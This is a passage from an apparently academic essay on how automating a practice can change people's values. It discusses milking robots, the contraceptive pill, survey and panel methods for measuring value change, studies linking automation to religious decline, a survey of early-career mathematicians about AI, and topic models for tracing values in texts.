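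Adding values up also assumes that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another at a fixed rate. In the care home example, with *w* at 0.75, an extra 0.1 of safety makes up for losing 0.3 of human contact, however little contact is left. Under such a sum, a resident's refusal is never final. Osman and d'Inverno point out that properties can apply to actions as well as outcomes, so a taxonomy can include a rule such as never lying. But in their weighted average, breaking the rule only lowers the score, so good results elsewhere can make up for it unless the program rules out forbidden options first.

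Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues agree that fixed weights are restrictive and suggest letting them depend on context. A driver, for example, might favour efficiency in general but sustainability in crowded areas. This would be more realistic, though each context would still have an exchange rate between values. Combining the values with a neural network would allow more complicated preferences, but people could no longer read off the weights. Moral graphs have no exchange rates. When two values conflict, participants may find a third that balances them, and if they can't, the graph provides no recommendation. Klingefjord and colleagues report that this happened about 4% of the time. A chatbot can use its discretion in such cases, but a care home considering whether to buy the robot still has to make a decision.

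Goods that exist only when a person does the task are the hardest to represent. A resident lifted unhurt into a wheelchair is in the same state whether a person or a machine did the lifting. A modeller could add an easily checked property recording that a carer did it, but a bored carer would satisfy it too. Edelman and colleagues make a related point about applause. A preference model can give people a reward for clapping, but this leaves out the appreciation that clapping expresses, which an equally loud recording would lack.

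Values cards come closest to describing such goods, because they list what a person attends to while doing something. A carer's card for lifting might mention the moment when a resident tenses up, or a chance to make the resident laugh. But if a robot used the card as a guide, the carer would have fewer chances to notice or do these things. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They ask people what they themselves would attend to and use the answers to guide a machine, but the ideal role for an AI therapist, for example, may differ from a human therapist's. They think the interview could be changed to allow for this. It could start by asking whether a machine should do the task at all, since a good description of how to lift someone doesn't answer that.

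## How values change after a practice is automated

A value model records what people cared about when somebody built it. Farmers who hand the milking over to a robot may care about other things a few years later, or understand the same values differently. Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, observed that value sensitive design had paid little attention to this, and proposed a taxonomy with five types of change. Each is easy to illustrate:

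- **A new value appears.** Sustainability hardly existed as a value of its own before the late twentieth century.
- **A value becomes relevant to a technology.** Privacy had little to do with electricity meters until meters could show when people were at home.
- **Values change in priority.** After a resident has a bad fall, a care home may give safety more weight relative to human contact.
- **A value changes in meaning.** Privacy used to mean mainly being left alone, and now often means control over information about oneself.
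- **A value changes in specification.** A safe refrigerator once needed a coolant that doesn't burn, and later needed only a low risk of explosion.

Van de Poel and colleagues have since tested the taxonomy on texts about energy. Milking robots are a good case to try it on here because researchers in several countries have talked to the farmers who use them.

### The milking robot

In a conventional milking parlour, someone brings in the whole herd two or three times a day and attaches the milking cups to each cow. A robot milks one cow at a time, at any hour. The cow walks into a stall, where the machine identifies her by a radio tag and gives her feed. A robotic arm cleans her teats and attaches the cups, and sensors record how much milk she gives, what it contains and any signs of illness. The farmer no longer has to milk at fixed times, but has to check the data, fetch cows that have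 stayed away too long and respond to alarms at night.

Dutch farmers began using milking robots in the early 1990s. In *Animal Deliberation*, Driessen (2014) studied how the ethics of Dutch dairy farming developed along with them. The study drew on interviews, farmers' meetings, trade literature and web forums, and did not aim for a representative sample. For *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms*, Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear (2014) interviewed 24 farmers in Britain. They recruited twelve robot users through the manufacturers and asked each to suggest a neighbour with a conventional parlour. They also observed and filmed work on three farms. This recruitment method was less likely to reach farmers who had given up on a robot, so the sample may make the robots look more successful than they are.

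One of the British farmers, whom the researchers call Simon, keeps 120 Holsteins in East Yorkshire. He bought robots in 2006 because he had trouble finding staff. By the time of the interview, he also had a moral argument for the robots, which was that his cows were calmer and happier because nobody forced them to do anything. He had rejected a layout with one-way gates that steer cows to the robot because he thought it would stop them expressing themselves and he might as well go back to a parlour.

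Manufacturers use the same argument, and Driessen describes the freedom of the individual cow as a norm that emerged together with the milking robot. This makes sense because when a person had to be present for every milking, farmers could not let 120 cows choose their own times, and few had any reason to wonder whether they should. Once robots made that choice possible, milking cows in a parlour at set times could look like coercion.

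Robotic milking may not give cows much freedom. Simon wanted a barn in which his cows moved steadily between the robot, the feed, the water and their beds. When two of them preferred to lie down and let the milk drip out, he called them lazy and fetched them. Another farmer had sold five or six cows because "mentally they couldn't take it". *Cows and Humans as Technology Users* (Kaarlenkaski, 2023) draws on 81 articles from a trade journal and interviews with 14 people on nine farms with robots in Finland. Farmers there cull cows whose behaviour or udders don't suit the machine, so a cow that won't go to the robot may be slaughtered. Kaarlenkaski calls the cows' freedom rhetorical rather than real, citing *Respect for animal autonomy in bioethical analysis* (2000), in which the bioethicist Kate Millar examined the claim that robots respect cows' autonomy.

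The robot also changed what farmers meant by stockmanship, their word for being good with animals. David, another pseudonym, milks about 300 cows in a parlour in North Yorkshire. His cows tend to come in for milking in the same order, so when one that is usually at the front comes in at the back, he suspects she is ill. Farmers who use robots get such signs from a computer and then go and look at the cow. Some told Holloway and colleagues that they tried to disturb the cows as little as possible. In an earlier paper that the British team quotes, Driessen and Leonie Heutinck described this as a change from caring for the animals to letting them take good care of themselves. Finnish farmers likewise wanted an unobtrusive cow because, as one of them said, "it takes care of itself."

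We shouldn't idealise the milking parlour. David has affectionate nicknames for his cows, but he also wants them milked quickly because a cow standing on concrete isn't doing anything useful. He worries that breeding for high yields has damaged their feet and fertility, a problem robots didn't cause.

### What farmers disagreed about

Some farmers used the hours they saved to watch their cows more closely. A farmer with a conventional parlour thought this was "madness", since there was no point in automating a job only to stand in the cowshed. Farmers also disagreed about what they could learn from a computer. One who had used both a conventional parlour and a robot said that the robot could detect an infected udder, but not whether a cow was bright and alert.

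Grazing divided the farmers most. Cows in a distant field don't visit the milking robot regularly, so many farmers who install one keep the herd indoors all year. Simon liked controlling what his cows ate. Another robot user asked whether visitors would really prefer to see the cows standing in a wet field with their backs to the wind. Farmers who did let their cows graze sometimes wondered whether they were doing it for themselves rather than for the cows, because a modern high-yielding cow may not get enough nutrition from grass alone.

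The robot can't have caused all of this. *Should cows graze* reports that about 20% of British dairy farms house their cows all year. The farmers interviewed for it were reluctant to say that either housing or grazing was better for welfare.

### The cows' side

All these accounts of happy, lazy and willing cows come from people. Kramer and Bovenkerk (2024), in *Dairy farming technologies and the agency of cows*, tried to use the cows' own actions as evidence. Between September 2022 and April 2023, Kramer visited a cow sanctuary and ten Dutch dairy farms, including one farm nine times. He followed individual cows and machines, helped with chores, and sometimes just spent time in the barn.

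The milking robots lured cows in with feed and could give an electric shock to any that lingered. Cows jostled for access because each robot served many of them. Some cows pushed the wrong way through one-way gates, and several stopped a feeding robot by headbutting it. The farmer said that the next model would carry an electric charge to prevent this. Cows seemed to like using other machines, such as rotating brushes that they could swing around to reach awkward places.

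Kramer and Bovenkerk conclude that technology does more than restrict cows, and that designers should treat cows' agency, roughly their ability to act on their own wants, as a value. A team could offer cows several prototypes and see which they use. Kramer and Bovenkerk admit that people would still make the larger decisions, such as whether a calf stays with its mother.

Most of the cows did what the farm required, even where only a flimsy fence held them. They may have been content, but Kramer and Bovenkerk also discuss an argument from the British team's *Re-capturing bovine life* that barn layouts, feed and monitoring train cows to fit the system. Watching a cow walk quietly into a robot isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

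### Which types of change the evidence shows

| Type | Possible example | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| New value | A cow's freedom to choose her milking times | Debatable, since it may be an old value extended to cows |
| Relevance | Freedom becomes a reason for choosing a machine or a barn layout | Good, as manufacturers and farmers both appeal to it |
| Priority | Control over feed comes before grazing | Weak, because nobody measured priorities beforehand |
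| Meaning | Good care comes to include leaving cows to look after themselves | Good for some robot users, but others disagree |
| Specification | Care requires checking data and fetching overdue cows | Good, because the daily tasks have plainly changed |

The cow's freedom may count as a new value if we list "freedom for cows" separately, but if we list only "freedom", then an existing value became relevant to milking. The evidence for a change in relevance is stronger because it doesn't depend on how finely we divide values.

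It is also unclear how much the farmers' new value matters to them. Simon turned down one-way gates because they would have limited the cows' freedom, although they would have saved him some fetching. But he kept the cows off grass and overruled the two that stayed in bed. He seems to value their freedom as long as it doesn't mean losing much milk.

The studies can't show that the robot caused these changes, because they have no record of what the same farmers valued before they bought one. Holloway and colleagues explicitly deny that the robot simply causes them. People who choose a robot may already think differently from their neighbours, and they usually change other things on the farm at the same time. Simon rebuilt his whole farm around his robot. Some Finnish farms also moved from 30 or 40 tethered cows to more than 100 loose ones, which could itself have changed how the farmers thought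 about dairy farming.

### Costs and hidden values

We lack a clean test of cause and effect, but one way a technology might change values is by making it easier to act on values that people already hold. The contraceptive pill is the standard example, and van de Poel examines its introduction in the Netherlands in some detail.

When the pill arrived there around 1963, the dominant sexual morality was still conservative, although many people's personal values had apparently begun to shift. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra argues that the pill let more people take the dominant norms less seriously, so that marginal views could become respectable. As their behaviour added up, public morality changed too.

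Safer casual sex can't be the whole explanation, because condoms had existed since the Middle Ages. Van de Poel adds two details from a history by Ketting. Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because they often failed, which might lead to abortions. The pill was reliable enough to reverse that argument. It was also less taboo, because taking it was separate from the act of sex and a woman could take it for medical reasons. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used the pill, and they probably didn't all want a sexual revolution.

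A shift in personal values can stay hidden when people misjudge what others think. Bicchieri calls this misjudgment pluralistic ignorance in her account of norms that most people privately dislike. It can last because the subject is taboo or dissent looks risky. If a new technology leads enough people to break such a norm visibly, the rest may discover that hardly anyone minds.

Something like this may have happened with the pill, though van de Poel doesn't say so. To show it, researchers would have had to ask Dutch people in 1963 what they thought of the old morality and what they believed their neighbours thought. Researchers can't safely assume that people secretly reject a norm. Even in the surveys of female genital cutting that Bicchieri cites, support and practice were about equally common in Chad, and in Yemen support was 41% while the practice was 22.6%.

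A dairy farmer, for example, might have wanted for years to have breakfast with the children, but thought that other farmers would call it lazy. A milking robot makes these breakfasts possible, and they become respectable once a few neighbours have bought robots too. An interviewer who arrived at that point might record family life as a new value, even though the farmer had held it all along.

The pill also seems to have created a new expectation. It prevented many pregnancies but hardly affected the Dutch abortion rate. Ketting argues that this is because people came to see pregnancy as something to plan, and so became less willing to accept an accidental one. This looks more like a change in what people thought they could reasonably expect than an old wish they could now express.

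### Consequences, perception and routines

People can also change their values because of something they learn from a technology. One British farmer, unusually, combined a milking robot with grazing. When he went to fetch his cows from the field, they came running and skipping. He had never seen adult cows do this, because under the old system their udders were uncomfortably full by the time he came for them. He had presumably always cared about their comfort, but he hadn't known how much the old milking times affected it.

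A technology may affect perception more directly. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who studied privacy and Google Glass (glasses with a camera and a small display), argue that technologies help shape how people interpret a situation, and so what a value such as privacy means to them. After the robots came, Simon said of his cows, "They're individuals not a herd anymore." He no longer drove them around together, and his computer gave him separate figures for each. But a Dutch developer of milking robots remembered a man at the back of a talk asking, "do you see the cows between all that iron?" In the parlour, David could notice when a cow was out of her usual order, but a robot farm has no such order.

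Swierstra emphasizes that people follow most of their moral habits without thinking, until a new technology makes the habits unworkable and they have to argue about what to do. For example, a farmer who switches from a milking parlour to a robot has to decide for the first time how long a cow may stay away from milking, and whether staying in bed counts as a choice or as laziness. Vetter (2021), in *Changing Values, Changing Technologies*, reports on a conference where Swierstra compared moral change to a DJ's mixing console, because the relationships between many things change together. At the same conference, Katharina Bauer and Julia Hermann argued that care robots may change how nurses see themselves, and that nurses may need to refine their moral skills or develop new ones.

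The philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra classify such mechanisms more systematically, into those that affect decisions, relationships and perception. A technology can add options or make existing ones easier or harder to choose. It can make new relationships possible, change what the parties expect of each other, or shift power between them. It can also change the information and metaphors that shape how people see a situation.

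Danaher and Sætra's scheme classifies how values change, which complements van de Poel's taxonomy of the resulting changes. The pill changed the consequences of a decision, which may have changed both the priority of sexual freedom and the meaning of responsible parenthood. Their attention to relationships is particularly useful for the milking robot, because the cow now has to come to the robot and the farmer has to answer an alarm at three in the morning. An account based only on the consequences of decisions and the information available could easily miss these new obligations.

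### Explaining a change without approving of it

Van de Poel separates the question of how values change, which these mechanisms address, from the question of whether a change is for the better. To explain changes, he borrows three rules from the sociologist Raymond Boudon. Researchers should explain a particular change instead of looking for a law of all value change, trace it to what individual people did, and show why those actions made sense to the people concerned. The claim "Robots changed farmers' values" breaks all three rules. To explain Simon's views, a researcher would start with his trouble finding staff, then ask how he chose his barn and what he noticed about his cows afterwards. The explanation should also allow for unintended results, since many farmers who each solve a staffing problem may together change what the industry regards as normal.

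A change in values is moral progress if people's values move closer to what is morally good, and regress if they move further away. It may also be morally neutral, or we may be unable to tell, perhaps because the technology has created situations that nobody has enough experience to judge.

Two people could accept the same explanation of how the change happened and still disagree about whether the milking robot was progress. One who thinks that cows should control more of their day could call it modest progress, while one who thinks that they belong on grass, with a farmer who knows each of them by sight, could call it regress. The explanation still has some bearing on how we judge the change. The argument about freedom might be right even if farmers had taken it straight from a sales brochure, but we would then have less reason to trust their judgement.

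### Can moral values themselves change?

Suppose that in thirty years most dairy farmers see nothing wrong with hardly ever touching a cow. Their beliefs about good farming might have changed, or what makes farming good might have changed. Which of these is possible depends on what values are, and van de Poel compares the main philosophical accounts.

Desire-based accounts define values by what people desire or, in most versions, by what they would desire under corrected conditions, such as being fully informed. Since desires change, values can change too. These accounts face a problem of relativism, because if a whole profession comes to want something bad, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. The philosopher Graham Oddie found that, under fairly mild conditions, people who care about each other could adjust their desires until they all wanted the same things. But if one member of the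 group is an egoist, the others may end up adapting entirely to the egoist, so this kind of agreement is not a good test of value.

Realists hold that values exist independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Most of them would say that the value of a cow's freedom was the same before and after the robot arrived, and that farmers only came to see it more or less clearly. This view provides a firm standard for progress, but it leaves open how anyone discovers that standard and why people who disagree about grazing can't seem to resolve their disagreement.

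Van de Poel thinks treating values as beliefs about what is good is more promising. A change in values is then justified if people have good reason, such as new experience, to change their beliefs. What is really good may have stayed the same. The farmer with the skipping cows fits this account well, since he had new evidence about the old milking times. For designers, the practical result is much the same as if moral values did change, because a machine that respected everything they had reason to value may later turn out to be unacceptable. Van de Poel therefore wants technologies to stay adjustable.

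He doubts that the pill changed moral values themselves. People's opinions about sex certainly changed, but he sees no obvious factor that would have made the correct sexual morality different after 1963. The pill did lower the risk of an unwanted pregnancy, which seems a good reason to revise a norm such as a rule against sex before marriage. But the values behind the norm, including concern for the children who might be born, could remain the same.

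Automating a practice complicates the belief-based account. Van de Poel stresses the experience people gain from a new technology, but automation also takes experience away. If dairy farmers thirty years from now see no loss, that may be because they have never milked in a parlour, much like the care home staff who had never lifted a resident. A change of belief is harder to justify when it comes from a lack of experience than when it comes from new experience.

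## Measuring value change with surveys and population data

The studies of milking robots had no record of what the farmers valued before they bought one. If the same farmers had filled in a questionnaire before the purchase and again five years later, a researcher could have compared their answers. That comparison would still be difficult, even leaving aside whether the robot caused any difference.

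### Scoring the answers

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures Schwartz's nineteen values with 57 items, three per value. Each item is a one-sentence description of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to look after the people close to them. Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

People use such scales differently. Some give 5s and 6s throughout, while others hardly go above 4, and raw ratings would make the first group look as though they cared more about everything. Values also guide choices mostly by comparison with each other. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, who used the PVQ-RR to look for short-term shifts after people talked to a chatbot, treat a value's importance as relative to other values. Researchers therefore centre the answers, which means subtracting each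 person's average rating from their score on each value:

$$c_v=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\in v}x_j-\frac{1}{57}\sum_{j=1}^{57}x_j$$

The first term is the average of the three ratings *x* for value *v*, and the second is the average of all 57.

To keep the arithmetic short, imagine a questionnaire with only three values. A nurse fills it in before and after her hospital buys lifting robots. (The numbers are invented.)

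| | Caring | Security | Achievement | Her average | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | +1, 0, −1 |
| After, if every rating rises by 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, −1 |
| After, if only achievement rises | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0, −1, +1 |

If every rating rises by 1, her priorities haven't changed, and she may just have been in a better mood. If only achievement rises, it overtakes the other two values, so her priorities have changed. But the rise also lifts her average, so caring's score relative to that average falls from +1 to 0 even though she rates caring the same as before. This effect is smaller with nineteen values, because a 3-point rise in one value raises the average by only about 0.16. Still, a reported decline in how much nurses value caring may partly reflect higher ratings of other values.

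Centring hides any change that affects all of a person's ratings equally. If a nurse becomes so worn out that she rates everything two points lower, her centred scores stay the same, even though her hospital would probably want to know about the drop. Researchers can show such drops by reporting the raw averages as well. They also need to add some questions of their own, because the PVQ-RR covers caring in general and not the value of lifting a resident with your own hands.

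### Questions that change their meaning

A farmer might say in 2006 and again in 2016 that it is important to be close to the animals. In the parlour, this meant handling every cow twice a day. With a robot, it may mean looking at each cow's figures over breakfast. The two answers are comparable only if the question has "measurement invariance", which means that people understand it and respond to it in the same way on both dates. A simple model of a rating shows what can go wrong:

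$$x=\tau+\lambda v+e$$

Here *v* is how much the person actually values closeness, λ is how strongly the rating follows the value, τ depends on how easy the statement is to agree with, and *e* is random error. Suppose the average farmer's *v* is 4 on both dates, λ is 1 and the errors cancel out. If τ is 0 before the robot, the average rating is 4. Once closeness includes reading a screen, the statement becomes easier to agree with, and τ might rise to 0.8, making the average rating 4.8. A researcher would report that farmers had come to value closeness more, when they had only lowered their standard for what counts as closeness.

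With several questions about the same value, researchers can test whether the same λ and τ fit both dates. If one question has drifted, they can drop it and compare the rest. The test is worse at detecting a change in the farmers' whole idea of good care, because all the questions may then drift together, which can look exactly like an ordinary rise in the value. When the test does fail, it may have revealed a change in meaning, which is one of van de Poel's five types of value change. The researchers would then have to ask the farmers what they now mean by good care.

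### How fast do people change?

Hofstede thought that cultural values take generations to change. Inglehart thought that people mostly keep the values they grew up with, so a society changes mainly because older people die and younger ones take their place. Surveys that question different people each time can't easily separate this from people changing their minds. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, give the example of a law against interracial marriage, which over 40% of American adults supported in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Support could have fallen because people changed their minds or because supporters died.

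To find out, researchers need a panel, a survey that returns to the same people. Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts of how someone answers the same question year after year. In the "active updating" model, people start from their last answer and adjust it, so a change lasts until something else moves them. In the "settled dispositions" model, each person has a fixed tendency and wobbles around it. If people update, their second answer should predict their third much better than their first does. If they are settled, the first two answers should be equally good guides. The test is

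$$E(y_3)=\alpha+\beta\,[\varphi\,y_2+(1-\varphi)\,y_1]$$

where the *y*s are a person's three answers, α is a constant, β is how predictable the third answer is, and φ is the second answer's share of the prediction. A φ of 0.5 means settled dispositions, and a φ near 1 means active updating.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from four-year American panels run between 2006 and 2014. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 showed no evidence of updating.

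One question was whether a woman who is pregnant after a rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all of these people had only been fluctuating, about 129 would have repeated their new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This is a little too low, because the 129 must also include some people who really changed. If everyone who really changed kept their new answer and half of the others repeated theirs by chance, about 37 people really changed, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

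On some questions, though, people under 30 made more lasting changes than older people. All six questions about gay rights also showed updating, in years when leading politicians were changing their position. Changes lasted better when they involved public behaviour, such as going to church or switching parties, probably because new friends and institutions helped sustain them. A milking robot might support a change in a farmer's values in a similar way, since the farmer has to work with it every day.

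The question about confidence in the leaders of the US executive branch had the highest φ. In the panel where the president changed between the first and second surveys, φ was 0.95. The same question now referred to a different administration, so it had lost its measurement invariance and the answers looked like a lasting change of mind.

The method would also fail to detect a change if something such as a technology shifted everybody's answers by the same amount, because α would absorb the shift and φ would not reveal it.

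Four years is also a short time, and Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer panels, some covering more than three decades. For 297 of 428 questions, the best-fitting model had each person drifting steadily in some direction. A model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112 questions, and a model of active updating for none. So lasting change is common but small. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put the average change Lersch found at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

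They thought the two sides seemed further apart than they were because both asked whether people change, not how much. They set aside random fluctuations in answers and divided the remaining variation into stable differences between people and change within people. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within people made up a median of 9.4% of this variation, and never more than 26%. This share was very low for religious identity and gender roles, and higher for satisfaction with life and confidence in particular leaders.

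This evidence supports Hofstede and Inglehart fairly well on general opinions. A design team could probably rely for some years on what carers tell it about religion or civil liberties. But the evidence comes from national averages, and few of the people surveyed had just handed their main task to a machine. Dairy farmers could completely change their minds about what good farming is without noticeably changing a national average.

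### Who is left to ask

In a workplace, one generation can replace another without anybody dying. Suppose that a hospital asks 100 nurses how important hands-on contact with patients is to them. Forty rate it 6 and sixty rate it 4, so the average is 4.8. The hospital then buys robots, and 30 of the 40 nurses who cared most about contact leave. The average for the remaining 70 is

$$\frac{10\times 6+60\times 4}{70}\approx 4.3$$

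The managers see a drop of half a point and may conclude that the nurses have got used to the robots, though nobody has changed their mind. If the hospital then hires 30 newcomers who trained with robots and rate contact at 3, the average falls to 3.9, again without anyone changing their mind.

A researcher can discover this by comparing the remaining 70 workers' answers with their own earlier ones. Their average was 4.3 before the robots came, so the first drop is due entirely to departures. It would be even better to keep surveying the 30 who left, because they know what the job used to be like and can say why they gave it up. That takes planning, since employers rarely survey former employees. If the first survey was anonymous, researchers can't match anyone's earlier and later answers.

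The societal values at the hospital have still changed, because the nurses as a group now care less about contact. New recruits will learn the job from them. If the hospital had wanted to preserve that value, it would have done better to keep the 30 nurses than to run compassion courses for the other 70.

### Laptops in Ethiopia

To show that a technology changed people's values, researchers also need to estimate what would have happened without it. In *How Modernization Instigates Social Change*, Hansen, Postmes and colleagues (2014) did this by studying an aid project that gave laptops to Ethiopian children. They compared 573 children who received a laptop with a matched group of 485 who did not, and questioned both groups before the laptops arrived and again six months later. The comparison keeps changes that affect all Ethiopian children from being counted as effects of the laptops. For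 example, if the average rating of some value rose by 0.6 in the laptop group and by 0.2 in the other (invented numbers), the estimated effect of the laptops would be 0.4.

The laptops had medium to strong effects on values and attitudes, particularly in rural areas. Children who had one came to endorse modern values more strongly. By convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, seven times the average drift that Lersch found over ten years.

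One reason for the difference may be age, since under nearly every theory children's values can change faster than adults'. Another may be that six months is too short for the excitement to wear off. The researchers also matched the groups instead of assigning laptops at random, so the laptop schools may have differed in other ways, such as getting more visitors and attention. And children who have just received an expensive present may give the answers they think the donors would like.

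Traditional values, as well as modern ones, grew stronger among the children with laptops. Perhaps children can become more modern without becoming less traditional. But this result also resembles the case of the nurse whose ratings all rose by 1. If the two kinds of value rose by similar amounts, the children's priorities hardly changed, and they may only have become more inclined to agree with survey items.

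An earlier laptop study by Hansen, Postmes and others had a related problem. Children's self-descriptions were related to how much they valued independence in the laptop group, but not among children without laptops. Using a laptop may have created this link, or the two groups may have understood the questions differently.

The Ethiopian findings are reasonable evidence that a new device can, within months, change what children say they value. They are less useful for understanding displacement, because the laptops gave the children something new to do rather than replacing an existing practice.

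### Robots and religion

Automation might also take over some of the practical uses of religion. People pray when they are ill or short of money, and in many folk religions shamans forecast the weather. If machines seem better at solving such problems, people may feel less need for God. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with an experiment and surveys of more than three million people.

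| People and period | Measure of automation | What the analysis controlled for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Number of industrial robots | Wealth, population, phones, electricity, attitudes to personal choice | Religion's importance fell about 3% a decade where robots were common and barely changed where they were rare |
| 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in robots, 2010–2015 | Income, unemployment, population, residents who stayed put | A fall of about 3% a decade where growth was fast, and no significant change where it was slow |
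| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in their occupation | Income, age, gender, politics, use of other sciences at work | Odds of believing in God about 40% lower for each standard deviation of exposure |
| 238 workers at an Indonesian food company, three weeks | How often they dealt with AI | Religiosity in the first week | A standardised effect of −0.19 on religiosity a week later |
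| 1,371 people in an experiment | Reading about AI instead of other science | How impressive and sophisticated the advances seemed | Religious conviction 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale |

The pattern across countries held when the team excluded Muslim-majority countries, which had few robots and little religious decline. Neither phones nor electricity explained the decline, so general modernisation is a less likely explanation. But the analysis with all the controls covered only 49 countries, and most people in them have probably never worked near an industrial robot. Countries with many robots may also have changed in other ways that nobody measured.

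American cities are more alike than countries are, so the second comparison is stricter. But each survey questioned different people, which can affect the results, as in the nurses example. Young, less religious workers may have moved to the cities where industry was modernising. The team adjusted for how many residents had stayed put, but this doesn't measure how religious the newcomers were.

The New Zealand survey followed the same people over time, so it is a better test of whether anyone changed. The difference of about 40% mostly compares different people, and those who become programmers may have been less religious to begin with. Jackson and colleagues therefore also looked at change within individuals, using 5,542 people who had taken part at least six times. When someone's exposure rose, their odds of believing in God fell by about 2%, compared with a difference of about 7% between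 people in the same analysis. The 2% figure is more relevant to whether people changed, and it was statistically significant even after controls for exposure to other sciences.

However, a change of job may bring new colleagues or a move to a bigger city as well as new software. Jackson and colleagues also found some support for their own alternative explanation, that jobs in AI involve more questions about how things work than about why they exist. It's also doubtful how much the survey measured AI, because it rated occupations by the importance of programming, and many web developers in 2012 would have written code all day without using AI.

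The workers in Indonesia reported their own contact with AI, which is a more direct measure. But the first survey asked about their general religious commitment, while the second asked how important God and prayer had been over the past week and how often they had prayed or attended services. Because the questions differed, we can't tell whether anyone became less religious. Workers who had dealt with AI a lot may also have been busier.

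The experiment randomly assigned participants to read about either ChatGPT and other AI systems or scientific topics such as photosynthesis. Participants then rated whether the reading strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. Because assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the texts caused the difference in answers, which was 1.05 points among religious people and 0.19 among the non-religious. But nobody read a neutral text. A believer may well feel closer to God after reading about photosynthesis, so the science texts might have raised conviction without the AI texts lowering it.

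Jackson and colleagues have good evidence that automation and religious decline are associated, in several places and at several scales, but they claim more than this by using the word "explains" in their title. Religious decline is also not quite the same as value change. Asking whether religion is an important part of someone's life comes close to asking about their priorities, although a yes-or-no answer can't show what has become more important instead. Belief in God is a belief about what exists, and a person could lose it and still value honesty and charity as much as before.

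### One survey of mathematicians

AI is now taking over work that mathematicians value for its own sake. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions about AI between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of the 266 who answered a question about their career plans, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the past couple of months. Almost all replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released AI solutions to more than 700 open problems, so the figure could be higher now.

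The survey shows that many young mathematicians are worried and records their reasons in their own words. It can't show what share of all young mathematicians feel this way, because the invitation spread through email lists, group chats and word of mouth, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against sweeping statements about what mathematicians believe.

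It also cannot show that anyone's values have changed. Respondents weren't asked about their plans earlier, so they had to reconstruct what they used to think, and they did so just after the announcement of an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A person can also expect to leave without valuing anything differently. One respondent feared that universities would use AI as a reason to hire fewer mathematicians. Another might leave because doing mathematics with as much AI as possible was less enjoyable. Both could be part of the 69.9%, although the first is worried about jobs and the second is defending an internal good.

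The comments show that people value different things in the same practice. One respondent had never cared most about personally advancing the field: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another compared an AI proof to a solid bridge between two mountains, which you can cross without touching the rock in the valley. A third spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, saw AI immediately find a shorter one, and decided to concentrate on concepts instead of technical proofs. That decision may reflect a real change in priorities, or it may be a sensible response to competition by someone who would still love to prove things by hand.

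The survey will be most useful if somebody repeats it, because asking the same questions in 2028 would show whether the answers had changed. It asked people to pick up to five favourite aspects of doing mathematics, and the limit makes them set priorities, much as centring reveals priorities in the PVQ-RR. It also asked whether they would still want the career if their main creative work became "proof digestion", meaning helping the community to understand proofs that have already been checked. But the replies were anonymous, so unless the team can match them to later ones, nobody will be able to tell whether mathematicians had changed their minds or different people were answering. A later survey might find mathematicians content with digesting proofs because those who were not had left the field. One respondent thought it would "just be a different crowd" who wanted to be mathematicians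 if AI solved all the concrete problems, but expected that people would still want to do it.

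## Measuring value change in texts

Old texts can show what people wrote before a technology changed anything, even if no one was planning a study at the time. For example, nobody gave dairy farmers a values questionnaire before the first milking robots arrived, but their trade journals from those years still exist. Finding values in such texts is difficult because there are usually too many texts to read and writers seldom name the value they have in mind.

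### Why counting words is not enough

The easiest method is to count how often a word appears each year, as Google's Ngram Viewer does for millions of books. *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies* (de Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin, 2021) describes this as good enough for a quick impression but unreliable for anything more precise. An article about encrypting electricity meter readings may concern privacy without using the word. Adding "private" to the search would find some of the missing articles, along with others about private ownership. Adding "cryptography" would bring in papers about security. Each extra keyword finds more relevant texts but also more irrelevant ones, and the researcher can't easily tell how large the remaining error is.

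A topic model instead finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "wind", "turbine" and "farm". Each group is a topic, in which some words are more probable than others, and the researcher decides what the topic is about. In articles on smart meters, the privacy topic included "preserving", "concerns" and "homomorphic" (homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting it). An article can therefore count as about privacy even if it never uses the word "privacy".

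One article that the model found this way describes how to combine readings from household meters. De Wildt and colleagues count it as a success because combining data is a recognised way to protect privacy. That is debatable, because the article's abstract presents the method as an aid to grid planning. It also states that the method can recover all the meter readings, which is unlikely to reassure a householder worried about privacy. A model that looks for values a text doesn't name will sometimes find values that aren't there, so someone has to read the text to check.

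### Building a topic for sustainability

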